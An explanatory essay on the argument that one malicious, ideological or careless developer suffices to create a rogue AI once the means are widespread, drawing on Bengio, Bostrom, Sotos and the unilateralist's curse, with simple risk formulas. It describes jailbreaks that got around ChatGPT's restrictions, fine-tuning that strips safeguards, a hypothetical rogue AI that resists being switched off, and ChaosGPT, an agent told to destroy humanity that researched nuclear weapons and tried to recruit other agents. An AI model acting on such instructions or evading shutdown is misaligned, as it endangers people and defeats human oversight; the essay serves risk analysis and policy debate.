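# The argument that one developer is enough to create a rogue AI once the means are widespread

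## The argument and its premises

The single-actor argument in AI safety holds that a catastrophe could happen even if almost everyone who builds AI does so carefully. Once the means to build a catastrophically dangerous AI system are cheap and widely held, one malicious, ideological or careless developer is enough, and the good conduct of the rest does little to help. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, made the argument in a May 2023 blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*.

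A rogue AI is an autonomous AI system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large part of humanity, whether or not anyone intended it. Bengio writes "potentially rogue AI" because a system can meet his definition without having harmed anyone yet. An actor is any person, group, company or state able to build, modify or run a given AI system. A trained AI model consists largely of parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. People count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs).

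### From "could" to "will"

Bengio starts from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a machine is possible. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a human would generally surpass humans, since it could copy itself across many machines, pool what the copies learn and read faster than any person. He infers from these that people could build a superintelligent AI (one smarter than humans in all areas) that pursues goals, and that such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harm to humanity. A rogue AI therefore becomes possible as soon as people learn the "recipe", his word for the principles behind superintelligence.

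So far, Bengio's argument concludes only that people could build a rogue AI. He raises the objection that this doesn't mean they will, and grants it. He then uses the single-actor argument to get from "could" to "will". Once somebody has discovered the recipe and anyone can get hold of it, he writes, "one or a few genocidal humans" who set out to build a rogue AI are enough. Hatred, grievance and psychosis already produce violence, but the damage is limited today because people in that state are fairly rare and, on their own, generally lack the means to harm humanity as a whole. A public recipe takes away the second limit and leaves only the first, especially if many people can also get the code and hardware.

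He calls deliberate construction the fastest route to a rogue AI and the simplest scenario to understand, but he describes others. An army that wants an edge in cyberwar, or a company competing for market share, might give its systems more autonomy and find that they pursue harmful subgoals nobody asked for. He also describes a slower process in which competition selects for more autonomous systems through thousands of small design changes. This last scenario fits the single-actor argument poorly, because no single decision by a developer produces the result.

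Bengio also argues in the post that even if researchers learned to build safe superintelligent AI, somebody else could still build the unsafe kind. His follow-up of June 2023, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes one way this could happen. He is fairly confident that people could build a superhuman "oracle", a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own. But it would not be hard to turn the oracle into an autonomous agent by writing a wrapper, a program that keeps asking it how to achieve some goal and then acts on the answers. A program called Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT, but it was harmless because ChatGPT was not capable enough to be dangerous.

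A safe design protects people only to the extent that everyone with the means to create a rogue AI uses it. Conversely, in the 2024 post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio writes that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it would in principle not need to solve the technical problem, because everyone could decline to run the dangerous experiments.

### The four premises

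Bengio does not present the argument as a numbered list, but his two posts of 2023 contain all the parts of one:

1. People know, or will come to know, the recipe for a rogue AI.
2. Using the recipe becomes cheap and open to many actors.
3. At least one of those actors builds or releases a rogue AI, through malice, conviction or carelessness.
4. The defences that exist at that point fail to stop it.

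If all four premises hold, catastrophe follows. Since each is a matter of degree, the sensible conclusion is that catastrophe is likely unless somebody makes at least one of them false.

Premise 3 covers more people than the phrase "genocidal humans" suggests, including developers who release a dangerous system in good faith. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a version of this case, in which a single research group that believes the benefits outweigh the risks can act alone and decide for everybody, even if most other groups disagree. The premise also covers careless developers who mean no harm. Bengio mentions the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

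Premises 1 to 3 do not depend on how many developers are safe. A thousand careful laboratories do not make one more laboratory any less able to build a rogue AI. If the careful majority makes a difference, it does so through premise 4, by building something that can stop the rogue system, or by getting rules passed that bind the other developers.

The four premises describe one route to catastrophe, but there are others. In the scenario that worried Bengio most in June 2023, someone finds an algorithmic improvement that yields a sudden jump in intelligence when scaled up with the data and compute already in use. The people who run that system then have "something like dynamite in their hands". This scenario doesn't depend on premise 2, because it involves only one well-funded laboratory. Keeping dangerous capability scarce would therefore block the single-actor route but not this one.

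### Enough to create, and enough to destroy

The word "enough" has two senses in the single-actor argument, and people confuse them. One unsafe actor may be enough to create a rogue AI, and premises 1 to 3 suffice for that claim. The claim that one unsafe actor is enough to cause a catastrophe is much stronger. Just as one arsonist can start a fire but whether the city burns also depends on the wind and the fire brigade, this claim depends on more than the single actor, so it needs premise 4 as well.

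Read strictly, Bengio's sentence about genocidal humans is about creating a rogue AI. Many short statements of the argument skip that step and describe destruction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that where numerous actors have access to a powerful technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes nearly the same statement, but with "might". Neither passage adds a separate premise about defences.

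Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, offers a more recent version in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He worries that there may be many malicious people and that, given an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Premise 4 is implicit in this condition, since killing millions is easy only if little stands in the way. Elsewhere in the essay he discusses defences, including the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei supposes here that AI systems do what people want, so the danger he describes is human misuse rather than rogue AI. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists "destructive chaos from weak actors" and loss of control to rogue AIs as separate categories of risk. The premises have the same structure in both cases, but a defence that works against a person with an obedient tool may not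 work against a system that resists being switched off.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on AI alignment for over two decades, makes a still shorter version of the argument. It holds that if any nation or group builds superintelligence soon, with anything resembling current methods, the most likely outcome is human extinction. On that view, every developer who builds superintelligence with present methods is unsafe, not just one bad developer among many good ones, and wide access only increases the number of attempts.

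Bengio supplied the missing premise a month after the first post. The last of four statements in the FAQ's probability poll is that humanity could protect itself with existing defensive measures, and premise 4 is the negation of that statement. He doubts the statement because societies developed their protections, such as those against crime, to deal with humans, and nobody knows how well they would work against a stronger intelligence. That is a reason to worry, but it falls well short of showing that the defences would fail. "Existing" defences should also mean those in place when a rogue AI appears, and by then the careful majority may have very capable AI of its own. The familiar reply that good AIs would outnumber and defeat the bad ones is an objection to premise 4, and someone who accepts it can still believe the other three premises.

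### What it means for a capability to be available

Premise 2 is also ambiguous, because calling a dangerous capability "available" may mean that many actors can use a model, run it at scale, modify it or train one. These differ enormously in cost.

Anyone can use a model without knowing how to program, by typing requests in ordinary language to a system that a company hosts or to a downloaded copy. The host can refuse requests and close accounts, though Bengio pointed out in 2023 that ChatGPT users had found "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that got around its restrictions, within a few months. When someone runs a downloaded copy, there is no host to refuse requests or close accounts.

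Much of a model's power comes from running it at scale, with very many copies operating at once. This takes a lot of hardware. Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, notes that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of GPUs, but that the trained system can then run in parallel as the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers. Someone with the weights and only a handful of machines can run the same model, but far fewer copies of it.

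Modifying a model usually means fine-tuning, a short round of further training that can add a skill or remove a safeguard. Bengio describes this as cheap and says it does not require high-end chips or the latest ones, though he acknowledges that it takes technical expertise. Wrapping a model in a program that turns it into an agent takes even less work.

The computation needed to train the most advanced models from scratch has grown exponentially, and Bengio expects that very few organisations will be able to afford it.

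Bengio's 2023 post describes a hacker who takes a pre-trained open-source model and writes new instructions on top of it, so a recipe for a rogue AI could be "generally accessible" without many people being able to train one. Premise 2 could therefore come true while only a handful of companies in the world can train a frontier model. It would be enough for one of them to publish the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, or for a thief to steal them. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but that does not show that hundreds of millions have the means to build a rogue AI. Anyone who puts a number on "many actors" has to specify whether they are counting people who can train, modify or use a model.

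### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Bengio identifies two differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which humanity has lived with since 1945. Building a bomb requires huge capital and expertise, which almost nobody has, and a single bomb destroys only a city or a region. The FAQ adds that nuclear material and the equipment for turning it into a weapon are hard to obtain, and that very few people can operate the finished weapons, whereas anybody can download software from the internet, generally without a licence.

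The idea is older than the current AI boom. Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote 25 years earlier that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and protected information, but that the technologies of the new century, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, would require neither rare materials nor large facilities. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom later imagined a world where an individual could make a nuclear bomb from common materials.

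The contrast with nuclear weapons is good for using and modifying a model, because copying a file of weights costs next to nothing, while each new bomb needs its own fissile material. It is much weaker for training, which requires a large capital investment in tens of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio himself notes that very few companies make up the supply chain for high-end chips, which gives governments a point of control, much as uranium does. The capital barrier does not stop a model from being copied once it has been trained.

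The difference in reach is harder to establish. *The AI Risk Spectrum* tries to show it through a progression in how many people one person might harm: five with a rock, a hundred with a bomb a few hundred years ago, some 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945, and potentially everybody with an AI more powerful than any earlier tool. The final step is openly an assumption about what the AI can do. The nuclear step is odd because no single person could have built or used the bomb in 1945, which is why Bengio thinks AI is different.

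### Which policy attacks which premise

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. By 2024, Bengio thought that people might already have found most of the scientific principles behind human-level AI. Developers could still keep details secret, and in the FAQ he suggests that they withhold some of the engineering tricks that make large systems work.

The two policies that critics of open access discuss most are aimed at premise 2. Limits on open weights would stop many actors from using and modifying a dangerous model. Controls on compute would stop them from training one or running it at scale. Each policy depends on the other. Bengio warns that chip controls accomplish little if the weights leak, since using and fine-tuning them needs no special chips. The controls could also fail if researchers found ways to cut the compute needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Withholding weights does not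 stop an actor with enough chips to train its own model.

Regulation works mainly on premise 3, by changing what actors do with the means they have. In the 2023 post, Bengio proposed using national law and international agreements to ban giving autonomy to systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. Amodei argues for legislation because the worst AI companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices. Such rules affect careless and competitive developers, but a licensing requirement will not deter someone who wants to destroy humanity. Regulation has to stop malicious actors through premise 2, by keeping the means out of their reach. Bengio also hopes to reduce the number of such people through mental health care, education and less inequality, which would be worth doing anyway but is slow.

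Defence is the way to undermine premise 4. In the FAQ, Bengio wants societies to prepare for someone creating a rogue AI despite every treaty, and he suggests that an international organisation develop a safe superhuman AI to help protect against it. He also lists more modest measures, such as better detection of pathogens and tighter rules on who can order synthetic biology products.

These policies can conflict. Limiting who may hold powerful AI also limits who can use it for defence. Bengio replies that only systems nobody has shown to be safe need restricting, which is a fair answer if somebody can show that a system is safe. Restriction also gives power to whoever is exempt from it, and Bengio's 2025 list of catastrophic risks includes concentration of power as a separate risk. The most extreme form of restriction would be a world government that watches every citizen at all times to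 make sure that nobody builds a rogue AI. Bengio rejects this idea and doubts that it would work, because such a government would put its own power first.

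## How a small chance per actor adds up

Very few people would build a rogue AI on purpose, and a careful developer is unlikely to build one by mistake. Premise 3 can still be close to certain, because it is a claim about everybody who has the means. Its probability depends on how many such actors there are, how dangerous each one is and how often defences fail. Nobody has good measurements of any of these.

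### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

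In Bostrom's version of events, Szilard cannot keep the secret. Every colleague he warns is one more person who knows it, and other physicists will have the same idea anyway. If the government bans nuclear physics, the students it shuts out will wonder why, and some will guess right. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, after the first few cities are destroyed, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing them. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken for anyone to build a bomb.

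Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. They might act out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred. With about eight billion people alive, that is more than 8,000 people, though the rate is his guess.

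The residual is part of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. For threats like easy nukes, leaving it would take preventive policing on an unprecedented scale. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world GDP that lasts over a decade.

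In Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, homemade nuclear bombs devastate civilization only because hundreds of people would each destroy a city, without needing to coordinate. A rogue AI is closer to his "moderately easy bio-doom" case, in which five semi-skilled people can spend a year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. Making the agent is much harder than making the bomb, but only one group has to succeed, and he thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

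### The chance of at least one

Suppose that N actors have the means to build a rogue AI. In a given year each has a chance q of producing one, on purpose or by accident, and each rogue AI has a chance s of getting past the defences. A single actor then causes a catastrophe with probability q·s, and causes none with probability 1 − q·s. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them causes one is 1 − q·s multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is therefore:

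1 − (1 − q·s)^N

Here N is premise 2 written as a number, q is premise 3 for a single actor, and s is premise 4. When q·s is tiny, the formula is almost exactly 1 − e^(−N·q·s), where e is about 2.718. The result then depends only on the product N·q·s, which is the average number of successful attempts per year. Halving the number of actors therefore lowers the risk as much as halving the danger from each one or halving the chance that defences fail.

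If a million actors each have a one-in-a-million chance each year and there are no defences (s = 1), there will be an average of one successful attempt a year. The chance of at least one in a given year is only 63%, because many years have none while some have two or three. If q stays fixed and N keeps growing, that chance approaches 100%, as Bostrom points out.

The risk grows with the number of years just as it does with the number of actors. Over y years the exponent becomes N·y, so even a risk of 0.1% a year comes to 63% over a thousand years.

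### Bengio's poll

People taking the poll in the June 2023 FAQ give a probability for each of four statements, all of which assume that society and its regulations don't change in any relevant way.

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone on Earth will intentionally tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
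- C: given A, someone on Earth will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defensive measures will protect humanity.

Bengio combines the answers into one approximate figure for the risk:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose PA, PB and PD are each 50% and PC is 60%. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so the middle bracket is 80%. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%. Bengio gave the same overall figure in a 2023 interview quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, although many other sets of answers would also produce it.

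The middle bracket treats B and C as independent, but they probably aren't, since a world that is lax about malicious users is likely to be lax about careless ones too. If C happened in every case where B did, the bracket would be 60% and the total 15%. If B and C happened together only 10% of the time, the minimum those answers allow, the bracket would be 100% and the total 25%. This difference matters less than the uncertainty in the four answers.

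A bigger difficulty is that B and C are about "someone on Earth", so PB and PC each cover all actors together and don't give N and q separately. Somebody who answers 99% to B might expect about five malicious attempts or five thousand. These beliefs have very different implications for policy, but they produce the same answer in the poll.

### A thousandfold cut in access

Bengio remarks that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". With the illustrative answers above, he is roughly right. An 80% chance that somebody does it corresponds to an average of 1.6 attempts. Dividing that average by 1,000 cuts the chance to 0.16% and the overall probability from 20% to 0.04%, a factor of about 500.

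It does not hold in general. The table uses the N-actor formula with s = 1 and cuts the number of actors from a million to a thousand.

| Each actor's yearly chance (q) | Yearly risk, 1,000,000 actors | Yearly risk, 1,000 actors | Risk falls by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.001% | 995 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 0.1% | 630 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% | 1% | 100 |
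| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |

The probability of a rogue AI can't go above 100%. If a million actors together make an average of a hundred successful attempts a year, when one would be enough, even a large cut in that number would mostly remove surplus successes. Bengio's remark therefore holds only when few successful attempts are likely to begin with.

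Even in the bad cases, reducing the number of actors delays a catastrophe. If each actor has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing one, a world with a million actors reaches even odds of a catastrophe in about two and a half days, while a world with a thousand actors takes about seven years. How much the delay helps depends on what people do with the time.

Bostrom is more pessimistic about a related measure, halving the apocalyptic residual, which he thinks would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. It might let an average individual kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these outcomes as about equally likely. The number of willing people needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the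 number of willing people helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% of a range of six powers and 10% of a range of three.

The same reasoning applies to access, because only people with both the motive and the means count. Cutting access a thousandfold covers three powers of ten. If the range spans about four, as in Bostrom's list from a million deaths to everyone, the cut removes roughly three quarters of the risk. That is well short of the 99.9% one might hope for, but far more than halving access would remove.

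### A model of how long civilizations last

John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, used almost the same formula to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), E is the number of entities that control a means of ending civilization, and P is each entity's yearly chance of triggering it. The probability that civilization survives y years is (1 − P)^(E·y), so the median lifetime is about 0.7/(E·P) years. Sotos treats defences as lowering E rather than giving them a separate term.

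To gauge E, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He argues that many people have relevant skills and that a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000, though he does not claim that all these people could end civilization. With that E and P at one in ten million, the risk reaches 1% in about ten years. He also considers a future in which a million hospital workers routinely engineer viruses to treat patients. If P is one in a billion, which he calls optimistic, the median lifetime is about 700 years.

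These two results are the same because E·P is one in a thousand in both cases. Each civilization therefore has a 1% risk over the first ten years and a median lifetime of 700 years. The model shows how steeply the odds of survival fall with time, and how little it helps that each person is trustworthy if there are enough people. It contains no evidence about P. Sotos writes that the model gives humanity a median lifetime of decades to centuries, but no observation rules out a P ten times smaller, which would make every lifetime ten times longer.

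E is also hard to estimate, even for nuclear weapons, which have existed for eighty years. Sotos puts it at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who claims that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch was delegated several levels down the chain of command, and even more officers had the physical ability to launch. During the August 1991 coup, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

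Sotos also assumes that E stays constant. If E grew by 1% a year, a median of 600 years would shrink to about 190. Growth in E is the more realistic assumption for a technology that is becoming cheaper, at least over a few decades.

### Developers who mean well

So far q has been tiny, as one would expect if the danger came from the apocalyptic residual. It can be much larger for developers with good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore happen if just one person overestimates its value by enough. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing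 aerosols, and one does so although the other nineteen decide against it.

The formula is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one. If the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single person gets it wrong 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. If the action is more obviously bad, with a true value of −3, p drops to about one in 740, and the chance that somebody acts reaches 50% only with some 500 people.

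Limiting the means of creating a rogue AI to a few responsible developers may therefore not be enough. Four laboratories that honestly disagree about whether a system is safe can be as dangerous as a very large number of people who are almost all harmless. The danger is greatest for systems whose risks are hard to judge, because nearly all well-meaning developers will avoid a system that is plainly lethal.

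Well-meaning actors can also correct for the curse, which malicious ones have no reason to do. Those able to act can hold a majority vote, which does almost as well in the model as perfect knowledge. Alternatively, each can require a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead. In a version of the model where the action is as likely to be good as bad, four people should each act only if their own estimate is above 1. If all four follow this rule, then when the action is worth −1, the chance that at least one of them takes it falls from about 50% to 9%. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore calls it a mistake to think that the curse affects agents as such. That is fair, but to make this correction each developer must know roughly how many others face the same decision, and must distrust its own optimism when competitors may not distrust theirs.

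The historical record supports the idea less well. Bostrom and colleagues give the good example of Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, believing that a few "could do little harm". But they concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession as a central argument against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may simply be more memorable. The stakes also differ, because a society can tolerate many bad initiatives for the sake of a few very good ones as long as it survives the bad ones, and it might not survive a rogue AI.

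### Where the formula goes wrong

The N-actor formula wrongly assumes that actors are independent. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack in his scenario would give other people the idea, which would raise q. A failed attempt might also frighten governments into acting, which would lower q. Systems built on the same model share its flaws. If a million people run copies of a model that misbehaves under the same rare conditions, their accidents will tend to happen together or not at all, so the effective N for accidents is closer to one than to a million.

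Defences are not independent across attempts either. Suppose a million actors each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a rogue AI, and defences fail half the time. If defences succeed or fail independently against each rogue AI, catastrophe is almost certain. If they work against all rogue AIs of that period or against none, the risk is 50%, however many attempts there are. Bengio's product fits the second case, since it multiplies by 1 − PD only once. The true risk is probably somewhere in between, because a weakness that lets one rogue AI through would let similar ones through, but a hundred attempts will also expose more weaknesses than one.

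The value of q is unknown because no actor has yet had the means to build a rogue AI of the kind Bengio describes, so the absence of catastrophes so far is almost no evidence of what actors would do with them. Putting a single best guess for q into the formula can also overstate the risk. Suppose there are a million actors and no defences, and that q is either one in 100,000 or zero, with even odds. Using the average, one in 200,000, gives a yearly risk of 99.3%. The correct answer is about 50%, because there is an even chance that q is zero and there is no danger. Bengio avoids this error by calling for the product to be averaged over the whole range of possible values.

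If actors differ in their values of P, the spread around the mean shortens a civilization's life, and does so greatly if one of them is certain to act. If the spread instead reflects ignorance about a P that all actors share, it raises the expected chance of survival, as in the example above. Sotos says that a spread always shortens a civilization's life, so that his results are a best case, but this is true only when the spread is among actors.

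Restrictions remove some kinds of actors more than others, and this may matter most in practice. If, out of a million actors, a thousand each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a rogue AI each year and the rest have none, the yearly risk with no defences is 63%. A licensing rule that turns away the 999,000 harmless actors but misses the dangerous thousand cuts access a thousandfold and leaves the risk at 63%. Screening that keeps out 900 of the dangerous thousand, and nobody else, lowers the risk to 9.5%.

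Bostrom sees some hope in screening during the early years of a technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Since the anthrax attacks of 2001, for example, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to vet staff with access to them. But he notes that no global system exists, so a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules. The people most determined to get around a restriction may be the ones it most needs to stop, and in that case cutting the number of users a thousandfold would reduce the risk by much less than that.

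### The sceptics' case

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards easy nukes. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 response to Bostrom's paper on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, hacking or the like let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though people often warn of this. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, one of the three philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg had plotted an index of weapon lethality and found that nuclear weapons were on a par with the AK-47 rifle per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and he found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

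This is good evidence against the claim that individuals have been growing steadily more destructive, but weaker evidence about what a new technology would do. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls Admiral William Leahy, an American chief of staff who knew a lot about explosives and was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. The history of explosives gave him no reason to think otherwise, because the danger came from physics that was only a few decades old. Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, immensely destructive procedures, though he doesn't claim to know that any exist. As a rough converse to Bostrom's hypothesis, he proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even with government as weak as it is today. He says he implicitly believed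 this for most of his life and now has doubts.

Hanson also worries that unlikely but extreme scenarios make bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Anyone can think of an extreme scenario in which stronger government saves the world and another in which it ruins the world, and it is very hard to weigh the two. Bostrom's paper describes the first kind at length but, by his own account, barely discusses the downsides of policing and global governance. The N-actor formula likewise counts the catastrophes that a restriction would prevent but has no term for those that the restriction might cause.

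## Who the one actor might be: malicious, ideological or careless

The N-actor formula assigns every actor some chance of producing a rogue AI but does not specify who the actors are. Some might want mass death, some might believe that AI should replace humanity, and some might make a mistake. These groups differ in size and in how close they are to the most capable systems.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans by who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. A careless developer could be behind either of the last two, because a system might come to pursue harm even if its makers meant none. Similarly, in Bengio's poll, statement B covers people who give catastrophic instructions on purpose, and statement C covers people who create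 a dangerous system without meaning to. Someone with an ideological motive could fall under either statement.

### A rogue AI as a joke

The clearest attempt so far to create a rogue AI on purpose was a stunt called ChaosGPT. In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT, the program that turned ChatGPT into an agent, told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, it looked up nuclear weapons and tried to recruit other AI agents to help with the research. When the article was published, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explains that it found the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear weapon, through a few Google searches but could only tweet about it, because it had neither the intelligence nor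 the means to operate a dangerous weapon.

One of the first things anyone did with Auto-GPT was to tell it to "destroy humanity", in a project called ChaosGPT. Read literally, statement B therefore looks close to certain, since somebody will give a capable AI a catastrophic instruction if enough people can. But ChaosGPT is poor evidence about how many people sincerely want the result, because the user knew that nothing would happen. Someone who types that instruction for a video might never do so if the system could carry it out.

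A sufficiently capable agent that follows instructions would act on a joke just as it would on a sincere request. Premise 3 therefore also covers people who don't believe the system can do what they ask. Bengio called ChaosGPT a joke "for now", because the same request typed into a much stronger system could be dangerous, whatever the user intended.

ChaosGPT's user also needed hardly any skill. People who wanted to cause mass death with earlier weapons had to acquire the expertise or recruit someone who had it, but a capable enough AI agent would supply it. The history of terrorism is therefore a limited guide to this risk, because attackers' lack of expertise was usually what saved people.

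### Aum Shinrikyo and the shortage of skill

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. It recruited scientists from among Japan's best students. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people. The subway was crowded and enclosed, which made it a nearly ideal place for the attack. The cult had also worked on biological agents, but that work caused no known deaths.

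Hardly any other non-state group has combined that much money and education with a wish for mass death. If Aum could not do it, a lone person with the same wish and no laboratory had very little chance. Later groups did no better. In 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs, but most of those killed died from the blast. At its height, the Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but it produced only weak mustard gas. Militants in Britain, Germany and India tried to make ricin, a poison from castor beans, but none of them used it.

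*Dark Speculation* (2025) explains this record with the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky's idea that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and would want to use one. This fits the facts about biological weapons well, but technically minded people do become terrorists. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog examined the education of 335 terrorists for their book *Engineers of Jihad* and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had been to university. These men lacked the rarer, more practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

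Occasionally one person has both the skill and the intent to do harm. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading American biological weapons researcher, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The letters killed five people, about a tenth as many as a gunman with no special training killed in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The low toll is only weak evidence about what Ivins could have done, because he mailed the anthrax to journalists and politicians and did not try to spread it over a city.

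Terrorists also have good reasons to avoid exotic weapons. Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026) reports on a study of AI and terrorism by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. The study found that guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. These methods are cheap and effective. Developing a new weapon takes time and money, and every test could alert the security services.

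Most of this evidence concerns ordinary terrorists, who usually want something that requires survivors, such as territory or a change of government. A rogue AI would be a bad weapon for them, since they could not expect it to spare their own side. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people who would not be deterred by that. Aum is the closest to an organised example, but a single case provides little basis for estimating a rate.

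### Whether AI supplies what was missing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites Aum and argues that similar groups could do far more harm with AI help, because a model could guide them through designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that AI assistants could increase the number of people with the required skills by orders of magnitude, and that the risk would grow by orders of magnitude too.

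One of the two assumptions behind that inference is that Aum lacked information. But Aum had trained scientists and still failed at making and spreading its weapons, the steps where written advice may help least. *Dark Speculation* cites a 2022 case in which MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model, generated a range of toxic compounds, including a known nerve agent. To turn such a list into a weapon, someone would still have to make the compounds, and many would prove unstable or useless. Trials of how much AI helps people with biology have given conflicting results.

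The people who gain the skill may well be more dangerous than those who already had it, whereas the other assumption is that the two groups are about equally dangerous. A specialist in pathogens has a career to lose and has spent years in laboratories among colleagues who might have noticed something wrong, but a chatbot's users have not gone through any such screening.

There is now a fair amount of evidence about how violent groups use AI. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which the plotters used generative AI. In Nigeria, Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in 57 sessions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed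 Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she found that both of the group's main factions used AI for weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past operations, and had adopted it faster and more systematically than earlier analysts thought.

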